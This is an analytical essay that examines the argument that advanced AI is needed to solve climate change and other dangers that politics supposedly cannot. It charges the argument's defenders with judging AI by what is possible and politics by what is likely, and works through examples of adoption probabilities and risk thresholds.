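# Unequal assumptions in comparing AI solutions with political ones

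## The argument that AI is necessary, and the charge against it

Many of the people who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) accept that it could cause a catastrophe, perhaps even human extinction. Some still defend the work. They argue that humanity already faces grave dangers, such as climate change, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and that AI can deal with these in time but governments will not. Critics reply that this argument rests on generous assumptions about technology and harsh ones about politics.

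Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, made this argument on 1 October 2024 at a summit on AI and energy hosted by the Special Competitive Studies Project. Disconnect's *silicon valley is sacrificing the climate for ai* points out that Schmidt funds this think tank. He had already named remedies such as better battery materials and smaller losses in power lines, and predicted that AI's needs would swamp them. An interviewer asked whether the industry could meet AI's demand for electricity and still keep pace with climate goals. Schmidt answered that the world would miss the goals anyway because "we're not organized to do it", and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". ITPro's *‘We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway’* takes its headline from his answer.

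That answer combines a forecast that politics will fail with a bet. The forecast was not an unusual view in 2024. Four weeks after Schmidt spoke, *1.5C Here We Come* (DSHR, 2024) quoted a summary of the United Nations' latest emissions report, according to which fewer than four more years of emissions at the 2023 level would use up all that the world can still emit while keeping warming within 1.5°C.

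Schmidt bet that AI would succeed, but he gave no odds or date and did not say who would have to do what with AI's inventions. He also judged politics and AI by different standards. By his account, politics fails if the world misses a fixed target, while AI gets credit for "solving the problem", which he did not define. Yet a climate policy that misses 1.5°C may still prevent a good deal of warming, and it would be odd to give it no credit for that.

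Critics objected more to Schmidt's bet than to his forecast. Disconnect argued that he considered only two futures, one in which the world misses its targets without AI and one in which it emits even more but has AI to help. He left out a third, in which governments take climate change seriously and do without generative AI. In *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, the scientist and author Gary Marcus called almost all of AI's supposed benefits "promissory" and wanted independent scientists, rather than investors with a stake in the outcome, to estimate the chances of success and the costs. He added that Schmidt had conflated large generative models, which consume most of the power, with smaller specialised systems, which might do more for the climate. Marcus's low opinion of generative models dates from 2024 and carries less weight as the models improve, but his request for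 stated odds doesn't depend on that opinion.

A commentary that Project Syndicate published before the Paris AI summit of February 2025 made a different point, and for the wider dispute a more important one. Suppose the optimists are right, and within five years an AI as capable as a human expert in every field delivers stable nuclear fusion or much better solar cells. People would still have to build the plants and pay for them, against the opposition of whoever loses by the change. Many of the technologies that net-zero emissions require already exist, the commentary notes, and conflicting political and economic interests hold up their use. If that is the obstacle, another invention may run into it too. (It may also not: an invention can be so cheap that the opposition gives way. But then the defender of AI has to argue for that.)

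### The argument in premises

Schmidt was defending the use of electricity, which is a long way from defending a risk of extinction. The same reasoning can support much larger gambles, however. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A grave danger exists apart from AI.
2. Advanced AI could remove that danger, or greatly reduce it.
3. Nobody will achieve a less risky remedy.
4. So the prospect of rescue justifies the risk that AI itself brings.

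The necessity argument depends on the premise that remedies other than AI are inadequate. Without that premise, the argument shows at most that AI would be useful, and many useful things are too dangerous to build. A defender who wants to justify a serious risk therefore needs to be pessimistic about the alternatives, which are mostly political.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has argued for years that AI is necessary. In 2018 he told a conference in London that he would be "very pessimistic about the world" if something like AI were not on its way. He said that progress on climate, inequality and disease was far too slow, and that one way out would take "an exponential improvement in human behavior" (The Washington Times, 2018). He was more definite in an interview with TIME magazine (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*). He compared AI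 to the cavalry and said that only more technology would solve climate change, because he did not expect collective action to come quickly enough to matter.

Later in the same interview, Hassabis discussed the dangers of AI and called for international standards on how companies build and deploy it. He said that cooperation between countries, companies and researchers was what kept him up at night. His hope for safe AI therefore depends on the kind of collective action that he thinks will come too late for the climate. These positions can be consistent, because an agreement among a few companies and governments may well be easier to reach than rebuilding the world's energy system. But his argument needs that comparison, and he did not make it in the interview.

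Other people hold the view too. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of differing opinions about AI risk, records six chains of reasoning from five speakers for the claim that superintelligent AI solves existential threats (those that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects). The reasoning begins with the threats, moves to AI's ability to identify and neutralise them, and ends with the idea that AI can extend human intelligence to problems now beyond it. No step concerns who would have to act on the AI's solution. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, collected the reasons people had given her for not slowing the technology down. One was that advanced AI would reduce other existential risks by enough to lower the total risk.

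### How much risk would a rescue justify?

A few writers have stated how much risk they would accept in exchange for AI's benefits. The best-known figure comes from Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who proposed the "Faust parameter" while working on safety at OpenAI. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, describes it as the highest probability of human extinction that a person would accept in exchange for continued AI development. Aaronson set his own at 2%. According to Häggström, Aaronson's reason is the necessity argument: many other things threaten to wipe humanity out even without advanced AI, and the hope that AI will save us from them is worth a 2% risk.

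Aaronson's original definition of the parameter, in *Should GPT exist?*, is a little different. He defined it as the risk he would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and said that his might be as high as 0.02. He discusses AI as a rescue elsewhere in the post, where he describes himself as a long-standing pessimist about climate change, war and the survival of liberal democracy, and asks whether AI can help. He answers that he does not know but wants to see what happens when someone tries.

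In a follow-up, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson gave more prominence to the possibility that AI could save humanity. He gave a probability of about 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or perhaps higher probability that it would play a central part in saving humanity. On balance he favoured going ahead, with extreme caution. This 2% is his estimate of the risk, and is separate from the 2% he gave as the most risk he would accept. The estimate improves on Schmidt's bet by setting a probability of harm beside a probability of rescue, but Aaronson does not give a figure for how far politics might reduce the same dangers.

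A risk threshold justifies development only if someone shows that the risk is below it. Häggström puts the present risk in double-digit percentages, and he reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of 10 to 25%. Anyone who accepts those estimates and a limit of 2% should want development to stop. Häggström also warns against applying the limit to each new model separately, because the risks add up. If every release carried an independent 2% chance of extinction, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98^35, or about 49%.

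*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) argues that AI's benefits could justify its risks only if the risks were negligible, for example less than 0.001% per century. That limit is two thousand times stricter than Aaronson's 2%, if his also covers a century. The paper reasons that a delay postpones the benefits, whereas extinction forfeits them permanently. Defenders of the necessity argument dispute this reasoning because they hold that humanity could die out during the delay.

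How fast would the other dangers have to grow for delay to be the worse choice? McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, works out an answer for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds in practically every field. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that research on safety lowers the figure by about one percentage point a year. It follows that haste pays only if each year without superintelligence adds more than about one point of risk from other sources. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards come nowhere near: together they amount to roughly 0.0001% a year, ten thousand times too little. A case for haste has to rest on dangers of human making, and McAleese points especially to future technologies such as synthetic biology and molecular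 nanotechnology. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the timing of superintelligence in a 2026 paper.)

McAleese says himself that his inputs are guesses. He also makes a more telling assumption, which he does not estimate. He reasons that a superintelligence with the right goals would be "powerful enough to eliminate all further risks", so total risk stops growing once it exists. This makes it true by definition that a system able to remove a danger will remove it.

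### The charge

Of the two middle premises, the one about AI concerns what AI *could* do, while the one about remedies concerns what people *will* do. Critics charge that a defender who combines them has compared AI at its best with politics as it usually goes, and has not shown that AI is the better way to reduce the danger.

The technical route to reducing a danger uses something that AI invents, builds or operates. The political route reduces the same danger through laws, treaties, public spending or restraint, without more advanced AI. The technical route requires both capability and adoption. Capability means that AI can produce the solution. Adoption means that the people, firms and governments whose action the solution needs will pay for it, permit it and use it. An AI that designs a vaccine has shown capability, but adoption still requires a manufacturer, a regulator's licence, government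 funding and a public willing to be vaccinated. Similarly, a device that detects hidden warheads is of no use to inspectors if a country refuses to let them in.

Dangers differ in how widely a solution must be adopted. In a best-shot problem, everyone is safe once one capable actor succeeds. For example, a single space agency can deflect an asteroid. In a weakest-link problem, everyone has to do their part, since one country that neglects vaccination can keep a disease alive for all the others. Some solutions consist of mutual restraint, in which each party gives up something that would benefit it, such as building more weapons.

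There is no settled name for the habit of judging the political route by what is likely and the technical route by what is possible, but "asymmetric realism" describes it well enough. The remedy is a symmetry requirement, which means judging both routes with the same assumptions about how people behave and the same standard of evidence.

Grace made an early version of the charge in 2022, about a narrower case. She wrote that some people who feared AI had spent fifteen years trying to design a perfectly safe superintelligence, yet dismissed slowing AI down because it would mean coordinating many people. She objected to "such different standards of ambition" for the two projects. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, goes further and questions the pessimism about coordination itself. She observes that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say that AI poses a huge risk,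 and asks what would stop them from arranging a pause. Her post consists largely of questions and does not show that a pause is feasible (she acknowledges that China's leader would have to agree). It does show that some of those who predict that coordination will fail are among the people who would have to do the coordinating, which is awkward for the premise on remedies.

The fault comes in three forms, and a single argument can contain all of them.

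One is to leave out adoption, as in the claim "AI will design a vaccine against any engineered virus, so engineered viruses will cease to be a threat." This skips the steps of making the vaccine and getting people to take it. McAleese also leaves out adoption when he infers the end of all further risk from a superintelligence's power, unless he means that it would act without anyone's consent. In that case adoption is unnecessary, but only because people no longer have a say, and a defender of the argument ought to state that openly.

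Another unequal comparison sets what AI could do against what governments will probably do. For example, someone might say, "AI could give us cheap fusion power, whereas governments won't agree to cut emissions." Both halves may be true without showing which route is more likely to succeed, since governments could also agree and fusion may never be cheap. Critics of climate models that rely on future technology to remove carbon dioxide make much the same complaint.

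Some comparisons let AI improve while holding the political alternative fixed. Someone might argue, for example, that "By 2040 AI will have invented far better batteries, and today's climate treaties are too weak." A fair comparison would give both AI and politics until 2040. By then governments, prices and methods of monitoring will have changed, even if AI stops advancing. They may have changed for the worse. Aaronson finds it plausible that Facebook's recommendation algorithm has already damaged American democracy.

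People who make this charge can still think AI is useful. The Project Syndicate commentary praises AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins, and expects AI to speed up research. The charge also doesn't depend on politics being easy. Häggström, who wants strict national regulation of AI followed by binding international agreements, calls achieving them "a highly nontrivial matter". Someone who honestly estimates AI's capability and adoption, does the same for the political route, and still finds AI more likely to solve the problem has answered the charge.

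The requirement applies to the critics as well. The Project Syndicate commentary argues that political and economic interests block the spread of clean energy, then recommends a tax on emissions from data centres and a rule that their largest owners and operators disclose those emissions. It does not estimate how likely governments are to adopt either.

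## Theory: why use one standard, and when unequal verdicts are justified

The symmetry requirement is older than the dispute about AI. Economists developed it while arguing about whether governments could improve on markets, and philosophers later used it to criticize each other's accounts of socialism, capitalism and the state. These writers also accept that two ways of solving a problem may deserve very different verdicts if someone can explain the difference, so a defender of AI could try to give such an explanation.

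### Changing one thing at a time

To find out what an institution contributes, an analyst has to assume the same kind of people in each institution being compared. Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan make this argument in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, a chapter of their book *The Reason of Rules* (1985). They objected that many social scientists treated shoppers and firms as self-interested, then left whatever markets did badly to a government that would simply do what was best. If someone predicts dirty air from a market full of selfish people and clean air from a regulator full of public-spirited ones, the comparison changes both the people and the institution. It doesn't show whether the regulator's powers cleaned the air or whether public-spirited factory owners would have fitted filters without any regulator.

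Brennan and Buchanan accept that people may behave differently in a parliament and in a shop, but they place the burden of proof on anyone who assumes so. The analyst has to derive the difference from the rules, usually by showing that a choice means giving up more in one setting than in the other. Michael Munger, introducing this school of economics for Econlib in 2026, explains ill-informed voters in this way. A shopper can have the same motives when she votes, but her purchase usually decides what she gets, whereas her vote hardly ever decides an election, so she has little reason to study the details of tariffs.

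The argument also doesn't require a low opinion of people. The encyclopedia entry *Behavioral symmetry* (Tilley, Brennan and Munger, 2025) recommends modelling everyone as mainly self-interested, while Munger's introduction stresses that people have mixed motives in both markets and politics. The argument works with either view, as long as the analyst keeps to it throughout.

Brennan and Buchanan do argue for assuming that everyone is selfish, but as a precaution. Someone who trusts a builder may still have a lawyer write the contract as if the builder were a crook, in case he turns out to be one. They think people who write constitutions should do the same. This is advice about designing rules, whereas the necessity argument is a forecast. A defender of AI can't cite the assumption of selfishness as evidence that a treaty will fail, just as the contract isn't evidence that the builder will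 cheat.

The chapter also gives a reason to look beyond average behaviour. In its model, the loss to society grows with the square of the amount by which a monopolist cuts output. Suppose half of all monopolists cut output to the level that maximises profit, and the other half don't cut it at all. The average firm makes half the full cut, so an analyst who studies the average firm expects a quarter of the full loss. The true average is half the full loss, because half the firms each cause the full loss and the rest cause none. When harm rises faster than misbehaviour, a forecast based on average behaviour underestimates the harm, and this can happen with both political and AI solutions. A forecast for a treaty should include the parties likely to cheat, and a forecast for an AI that designs vaccines should include the people who would ask it for a pathogen.

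### From markets and governments to technology and politics

Brennan and Buchanan compared two sets of rules for the same people. Their argument doesn't automatically apply to the technical and political routes, because these aren't two sets of rules. The parts of the technical route are therefore worth considering separately.

Pessimism about politics transfers most easily to the adoption of AI solutions, because the governments that would have to sign a treaty or pay for prevention are often the same ones that would have to license, buy and permit whatever AI invents. For example, someone might say that governments are too short-sighted to stockpile masks and monitor sewage for new viruses, so the world needs AI-designed vaccines. But a finance ministry would also have to pay for vaccine factories before anyone knew whether an outbreak was coming. Someone who thinks short-sightedness rules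 out the masks would need to explain why it doesn't also rule out the factories.

Shortsighted ministers might fail to monitor sewage before an outbreak but still buy vaccines once it has started and voters are frightened. That would explain the difference in their behaviour without assuming different motives, which is the kind of explanation Brennan and Buchanan ask for. A similar explanation may apply when an invention changes the consequences of a choice. A minister who would lose the next election over a carbon tax may gladly subsidise a cheap battery.

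Brennan and Buchanan's rule doesn't cover capability. Whether a molecule blocks a virus doesn't depend on anyone's motives, so no assumption about behaviour affects how likely it is. A defender may therefore be as optimistic about chemistry and as pessimistic about parliaments as the evidence allows without breaking the rule.

Getting an AI with the capability still depends on people. Someone has to fund it, and competing companies have to take enough care that it doesn't cause the catastrophe first. A defender who thinks rivals never hold back when doing so would hurt them has to apply that belief to AI developers as well.

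So the argument about behaviour covers adoption and the safe development of AI, but the defender needs a separate rule about evidence to judge what is technically possible.

### Comparing things that could exist

In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), Demsetz criticised what he called the "nirvana approach", in which an economist compares an existing arrangement with an ideal and declares the arrangement inefficient because it falls short. He preferred to compare arrangements that could actually exist. Economists can still use an ideal as a yardstick under his approach, so long as they measure every practical alternative against it (Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint*, 2021, quotes the passage at length). Limiting warming to 1.5°C can be such a yardstick, and the fair comparison is between how far the AI and political routes would each probably miss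 it.

Demsetz was writing about invention. Kenneth Arrow had argued in 1962 that a free-enterprise economy would invest too little in research, and had concluded that the government or some other body outside the profit system should finance it. Demsetz replied that nobody could establish this by examining free enterprise alone. Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), a sympathetic account, compares Arrow to a skating judge who watches the first contestant and then gives the prize to the second without watching her. It concedes that Arrow discussed some drawbacks of government finance at the end of his paper. Demsetz complained that people trusted government too readily, whereas people who make the necessity argument find fault with politics and then choose AI without examining it.

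Demsetz thought the nirvana approach was prone to three fallacies, and a careless argument for AI can contain all of them. The "grass is always greener" fallacy is to infer from one arrangement's failings that another must be better. The "free lunch" fallacy is to ignore costs. Demsetz's example was iron ore. Some of it stays in the ground because digging it up would cost more than it is worth, and nobody takes this as proof that mining is inefficient. By the same reasoning, a treaty that leaves some danger in place may still be the best arrangement available, and a case for an AI solution has to count all its drawbacks, including the risk of building the AI. The "people could be different" fallacy is to ignore how people ordinarily behave, as in a plan to vaccinate a country that assumes nobody will refuse.

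Demsetz also made the comparison he asked of others. Arrow had pointed out that private investors avoid risk. Demsetz asked whether officials were any bolder, and argued that politicians put off postal service improvements that looked promising for fear of losing votes over layoffs. The example is open to doubt, but he was checking government for the same weakness Arrow had found in private investors.

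Philosophers had a similar dispute about socialism. In *Why Not Socialism?* (2009), G. A. Cohen described a camping trip on which friends share their equipment and chores. He then imagined the trip on capitalist lines. One camper finds an apple tree and will share the apples only if the others do some of her work, and another charges for explaining how to crack nuts. Cohen thought hardly anyone would want to go on the second trip. Jason Brennan (not Buchanan's co-author) replied in *Why Not Capitalism?* (2014), having sketched his objection in a blog post of the same title. In the post, campers own property and are generous with it until they start to behave "like Marxists". Harry stops fishing because he expects the others to feed him, two campers strip the orchard until the trees die, and Sylvia, who runs the shared facilities, murders everyone who has a garden. Brennan agrees that a Marxist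 would object to comparing an idealised version of one system with a bad version of another, and that the objection would be right, but he says Cohen made the same kind of comparison.

According to a review on Econlib (2014), Cohen's mistake was to mix different dispositions with different institutions. Brennan and Buchanan had made a very similar complaint. Cohen had a partial defence, since he was asking whether socialism was desirable and took up its feasibility separately. His outline of the book, which Habermas-Rawls (2009) reproduced, has a chapter on whether the obstacles are human selfishness or "poor social technology". A similar question applies to every danger that AI is supposed to remove. If people want a solution but lack the means, an invention may be all they need, whereas the Project Syndicate commentary's warning applies if the obstacle is a conflict of interests.

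Comparing AI at its best with politics at its best would be fair, but it wouldn't tell us much. Hall (2016), in *Skepticism about unconstrained utopianism*, doubts that either Cohen or Brennan proved anything about how people should live, because a writer can invent morally perfect people who live happily under almost any rules. In Hall's own example, perfectly moral flatmates with unequal incomes split the rent in a way that satisfies neither Cohen's principles nor Brennan's. Politics at its best would have cut emissions decades ago, but the necessity argument is about what will happen, so its defenders and critics have to compare how AI and politics will probably turn out.

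Christopher Freiman drew out a further consequence in *Unequivocal Justice* (2017), a book about liberal theories of the state. According to Andrew I. Cohen's review, Freiman accuses followers of the philosopher John Rawls of a "self-obviating" idealisation. They call for a strong state because people are unjust, and then assume that the people who run the state will be just. But if everyone were reliably just, the state would be unnecessary. Some arguments for AI have the same flaw. They assume that governments would promptly adopt every clean technology an AI designed, but governments that cooperative could do a great deal now with the technologies they have. This objection doesn't apply to every danger, because even perfectly cooperative governments can't vaccinate anyone against a disease for which there is no vaccine.

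Freiman also imagines a "Twin Rawls", who believes that people pursue justice in markets and only their own interests in politics, and so rejects the state from the outset. Most readers would find Twin Rawls's argument too easy. A defender of AI can similarly imagine a twin who credits governments with every treaty they could conceivably sign, but AI only with what it has already delivered. If the twin's comparison seems unfair, the defender's own comparison may be unfair too.

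The reviewer thinks Freiman's opponents can reply that people need referees and can get them to behave better than players by choosing them carefully, teaching the public to expect honesty and punishing corruption heavily. The reviewer adds that Freiman would probably answer that the people who choose the referees have the usual vices. But the opponents' reply is at least of the right type, since it gives a mechanism that would make referees behave differently from players and that others can check.

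### A fix that takes people as they are

The best defence of unequal verdicts on AI and politics also includes a mechanism. It comes from Alvin Weinberg, who directed the Oak Ridge National Laboratory and coined the phrase "technological fix". In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) asked whether engineers could find quick fixes for social problems, meaning inventions that would remove a problem without anyone having to change their attitudes, or would at least make it easier to settle.

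Weinberg's idea seems to satisfy Brennan and Buchanan's rule. He can assume that people are equally stubborn on both routes and still be pessimistic about politics and optimistic about technology, because only the political route has to change what people do.

Much depends, however, on which fix one has in mind. Weinberg's model was the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. According to *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All* (Johnston, 2018), he saw in it a powerful technology that had neutralised an enemy's aggression and bypassed diplomacy and alliances. One government paid for the bomb and used it, so it did need very few willing people. But it also left the world with the danger of nuclear war, which is now one of the dangers people hope AI will remove. Weinberg admitted, as quoted in Newberry's *Technological Fix*, that fixes are "at best temporary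 expedients" and create new problems while solving old ones.

One of his worse ideas was to provide air conditioners for people in the slums, which he proposed to President Johnson's science adviser after noticing that riots in American cities tended to break out in hot weather. Technology and Society's *Book Review* of a history of such thinking calls it ludicrous to expect air conditioners to solve problems created by centuries of racial discrimination. The reviewer adds that a poor family might still be glad of one, especially if somebody else paid the electricity bill. The proposal left open who would pay that bill.

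Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson tried to say in advance which fixes would work. Their article in *Nature* (2008) contrasted vaccination with teaching children to read. Both matter and both attract plenty of research, but vaccines have brought great progress against disease, and nothing comparable exists for reading. Hill, in *Three rules for technological fixes*, lists the conditions they drew from this:

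1. The technology largely embodies the chain of cause and effect that connects the problem to its solution.
2. People can judge its effects by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria.
3. The research improves a standardised technical core that already exists.

ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* explains that a vaccine takes care of almost all the variables that matter, so it meets the first condition. The best way to teach reading depends on the circumstances, so a teaching method doesn't work as reliably from place to place as a vaccine does. A technology can meet the conditions and still have downsides. Pielke observes in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix* that technologies that work always have them, such as the side effects of vaccines.

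These conditions apply to particular inventions, and "AI" is too broad a category to test against them. An AI that designs another vaccine of a familiar type does well on all three. A promise that AI will solve climate change does badly on the first, because turning an AI's ideas into lower emissions takes construction, financing and the closing of coal plants, all of which lie outside the technology. The conditions are also a better guide to whether a fix works when people use it than to whether they will use it. For example, a vaccine protects people in every country where they take it, but nothing about the vaccine guarantees that they will take it.

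Weinberg's defence therefore holds for some inventions but not others, depending on how many other people an invention relies on and how much it requires of them.

### How many have to act

David Hume described the difficulty in the eighteenth century, in a passage that Munger quotes for Econlib. Two neighbours who share a meadow can easily agree to drain it, since each knows that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. A thousand neighbours will never manage it, because they can't work out a plan together and each looks for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest. The number of people explains the difference even if the thousand are no worse than the two, so Brennan and Buchanan shouldn't object to a verdict based on it.

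However, the number who have to act can be smaller than the number who benefit. A best-shot problem requires only one participant to succeed, while a weakest-link problem requires all of them to.

Suppose ten states decide independently, and eliminating a disease requires all ten to act. If each acts with probability 0.9, the chance that they all do is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Now suppose a different danger disappears once any one of the ten deals with it. Even if the states are reluctant and each acts with probability only 0.2, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. For the chance of eliminating the disease to be that high, each state would have to act with a probability of almost 0.99.

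Someone who expects an invention to succeed and a treaty to fail may be reasoning this way, without any special faith in engineers. But three features of the example require caution.

One is the requirement that all ten states take part. If the plan can survive one absentee, the chance of success rises from 35% to about 74%, and if it can survive two, to 93%. People who write treaties know this and can often design them to tolerate absentees. Many political solutions don't need full participation. Cuts in emissions add up, so a country that stays out makes the result worse without ruining it. A defender who treats climate policy as a weakest-link problem makes it look harder than it is.

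Another is independence. Suppose the ten states copy one another, so that either all of them act or none does. The problem that needs all ten then has a 90% chance of being solved, and the problem that needs only one has a 20% chance, which reverses the ranking. Real states fall somewhere in between, and diplomats try to link states' decisions, for instance by letting a treaty take effect only once enough countries have joined. Attempts at an invention can also be linked, but less helpfully. If ten laboratories are looking for something that the laws of physics don't allow, having more laboratories doesn't raise the chance of success.

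The last is that the 89% is the chance that somebody acts, whether or not the others want it. If ten states could each cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, and each had a 0.2 chance of doing so, there would be the same 89% chance that at least one state changed the climate for all of them. Needing few willing people raises the chance of a reckless act by as much as it raises the chance of a rescue.

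### Four cases

Inventing a vaccine is close to a pure best-shot problem. Once one laboratory has a vaccine that works, others can copy it or buy it, and failed attempts elsewhere do no harm. If AI makes one laboratory much better, the whole world has a better chance of getting the vaccine. Vaccination has to happen country by country, but a country that vaccinates its own people gets much of the benefit even if its neighbours don't vaccinate theirs.

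Eradicating the disease is a weakest-link problem even with a better vaccine, but the vaccine can make each country's task easier, and small improvements in each country can greatly raise the chance of eradication. If a vaccine that needs no refrigeration raises each country's probability of success from 0.9 to 0.99, the chance that all ten succeed rises from 35% to 90%. The technical route still depends on the same ten countries as the political route, so anyone forecasting its success has to explain why the improvement would reach the least able and least willing of them.

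Weapons inspection could belong to either type, depending on the method. Watching another state's missile silos or nuclear tests from a distance is a best-shot problem, because one state with good satellites or seismometers can do it without permission and share what it learns with everyone. An inspector who has to open a warhead store needs the consent of the state that owns it. If a treaty depends on opening the stores of five states, any of the five can block it. A better detector helps only if it gives the owners a reason to let inspectors in, perhaps by confirming that a warhead is real without revealing how it works.

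Restraining an arms race is harder still. It differs from other tasks that everyone must carry out because a country that sees all its rivals holding back may have its best chance to get ahead. In eradication, by contrast, seeing all the others do their part usually gives a country good reason to finish the job at home.

Brennan and Buchanan use a two-player game to show how fragile restraint can be. Each player can cooperate or cheat. Cheating pays a dollar more than cooperating if the other player cooperates, and twenty dollars more if the other cheats. Purely selfish players both cheat and end up worse off than if both had cooperated. If each player instead has a little goodwill, so that a dollar for the other is worth ten cents to him, he will give up the extra dollar but not the extra twenty. He will cooperate if he is confident that the other will, but for that he has to expect about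 90% of the people he meets to share his goodwill.

The problem gets worse with more players. Brennan and Buchanan suggest that when someone faces ten others, a single cheat may wipe out the gains, and that the rest may then stop cooperating because the cheat's success seems unfair. If a player needed the same 90% confidence that none of the ten would cheat, each would have to be about 99% reliable. The agreement could therefore collapse even if most of the players were decent.

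A defender of AI can fairly use this to explain pessimism about disarmament. But AI, however clever, would help only if it made cheating easier to detect or less rewarding, or provided a defence that made the rival's weapons useless. Governments would still have to act on any cheating that was detected and punish it. One government might build the defence alone, but its rivals could respond by building more weapons, which would restart the race.

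### A test for unequal verdicts

Favouring the technical route is fair when its defender can show that it needs fewer actors, or more willing ones, than the political route to reduce the danger by the same amount. The count must include everyone needed to achieve that reduction. One laboratory can invent a vaccine, but a defender who counts only the laboratory leaves out everyone needed to turn the invention into a reduction in danger, while still counting everyone the political route needs.

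Deflecting an asteroid passes easily, because a treaty can't change an asteroid's course. A very cheap battery needs millions of buyers, so it can't pass on numbers, but it can pass on willingness if people would buy it for their own benefit. The defender would then need evidence about prices and what people have bought in similar circumstances. Whether stable fusion power passes depends on what the plants cost and who can block them. A superintelligence that acted without anyone's consent would also pass, so the test shouldn't be used to judge whether a solution is desirable.

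The test can also favour political solutions. If Grace's examples are a guide, few people would have to agree to a pause in AI development. But a pause is a case of mutual restraint, and each of them would be giving up something valuable. A forecast therefore has to quantify how much their small number helps the chances of a pause and how much their reluctance reduces them.

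## Putting adoption into the calculation

Someone who has counted the actors a solution needs, and judged how willing they are, still has to turn the result into a probability. For the technical route this takes three numbers:

P(success) = P(capability) × P(AI causes no catastrophe, given capability) × P(adoption, given both)

An AI that can cure every disease is probably more dangerous than one that designs batteries, so a defender who assumes a superintelligence when estimating capability has to assume one when estimating risk too. The estimate of adoption also assumes that the solution exists and that AI hasn't already caused a disaster.

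Suppose capability has a probability of 0.8, and AI then avoids catastrophe with a probability of 0.9. Multiplying only these two numbers gives a 0.72 chance of success, but it treats adoption as certain, an assumption few people would state explicitly. If the probability of adoption is actually 0.4, the chance of success falls to about 0.29, so leaving adoption out makes the technical route look 2.5 times as likely to succeed as it is.

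Low adoption also reduces the risk worth taking, because it shrinks AI's benefit without making AI any safer. Suppose a danger has a 20% chance of killing everyone unless somebody removes it, and an AI is certain to find the remedy. If people are certain to adopt the remedy, building the AI improves humanity's chance of survival as long as the AI's own risk is below 20%. If the chance of adoption is 40%, the remedy raises the chance of survival only from 80% to 88%, so building the AI helps only if its own risk is below about 9%.

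### Adoption after politics has failed

Defenders of the necessity argument want AI for futures in which politics fails, so they should estimate adoption in those futures. Political failure is evidence about the people involved, many of whom would also have to adopt whatever AI invents.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose that governments' willingness to cooperate is high with a probability of 0.3 and otherwise low. The political route succeeds with a probability of 0.6 if willingness is high and 0.05 if it is low. Adoption of an AI solution succeeds with a probability of 0.9 if willingness is high and 0.3 if it is low. Out of 1,000 equally likely futures, this gives:

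| Willingness | Futures | Politics succeeds | Politics fails | Adoption would succeed after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 300 | 180 | 120 | 108 |
| Low | 700 | 35 | 665 | about 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 215 | 785 | about 308 |

Across all 1,000 futures, the chance of adoption is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48. But 215 of those futures, most of them cooperative, don't need the AI solution. In the other 785, the chance of adoption is 308/785, or about 0.39.

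That weakens the case for the technical route but doesn't refute it. With the earlier figures for capability and catastrophe, the chance that AI removes the danger after politics has failed is 0.72 × 0.39, or about 0.28. Building AI as well as trying politics would raise the overall chance of removing the danger from about 22% to 42%, but with an 8% chance of an AI catastrophe. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how bad the original danger is. The correction from 0.48 to 0.39 is much smaller than the error of leaving adoption out.

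A defender who is certain that politics will fail because governments won't cooperate has to use 0.3, the figure for low willingness. AI's chance of success then drops to about 0.22 and the political route's to 0.05, so the defender can still prefer AI. But the defender can't combine 0.05 for the treaty with 0.9 for the vaccine.

A political failure is weaker evidence about adoption when one actor can use the invention alone, as in a best-shot problem, or when the political remedy was too expensive and the invention is cheap. But unwillingness to cooperate may also make AI more dangerous, since governments that can't agree on emissions may not agree on safety rules for AI companies either. In that case, the 0.9 is also too high.

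### Bostrom's threshold

In some calculations, the answer to doubts about adoption is that the benefit is enormous. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts his case for speed from the roughly 170,000 people who already die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He takes a "person-affecting" perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. This choice favours speed, because extinction is a much greater loss if future generations count too. Bostrom leaves their interests for later work, and notes his 2003 result that, from the wider perspective, even very long delays can be best if they reduce existential risk.

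His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left to live. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If x is the probability that AI kills everyone at launch, then launching raises life expectancy when

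(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. (Aaronson's limit was 2%.)

A successful launch in this model lengthens every living person's life, so adoption is 1. Suppose instead that only a share s of people receive the benefit and the rest keep their 40 years. The condition becomes

(1 − x) × [1,400s + 40(1 − s)] > 40

Bostrom doesn't make this adjustment, and the thresholds below for shares under 100% are not his. The last column uses a much smaller benefit that he also considers, a life expectancy of 60 years instead of 40.

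| Share of people who benefit | Threshold if they can expect 1,400 years | Threshold if they can expect 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 33% |
| 50% | 94% | 20% |
| 10% | 77% | 5% |
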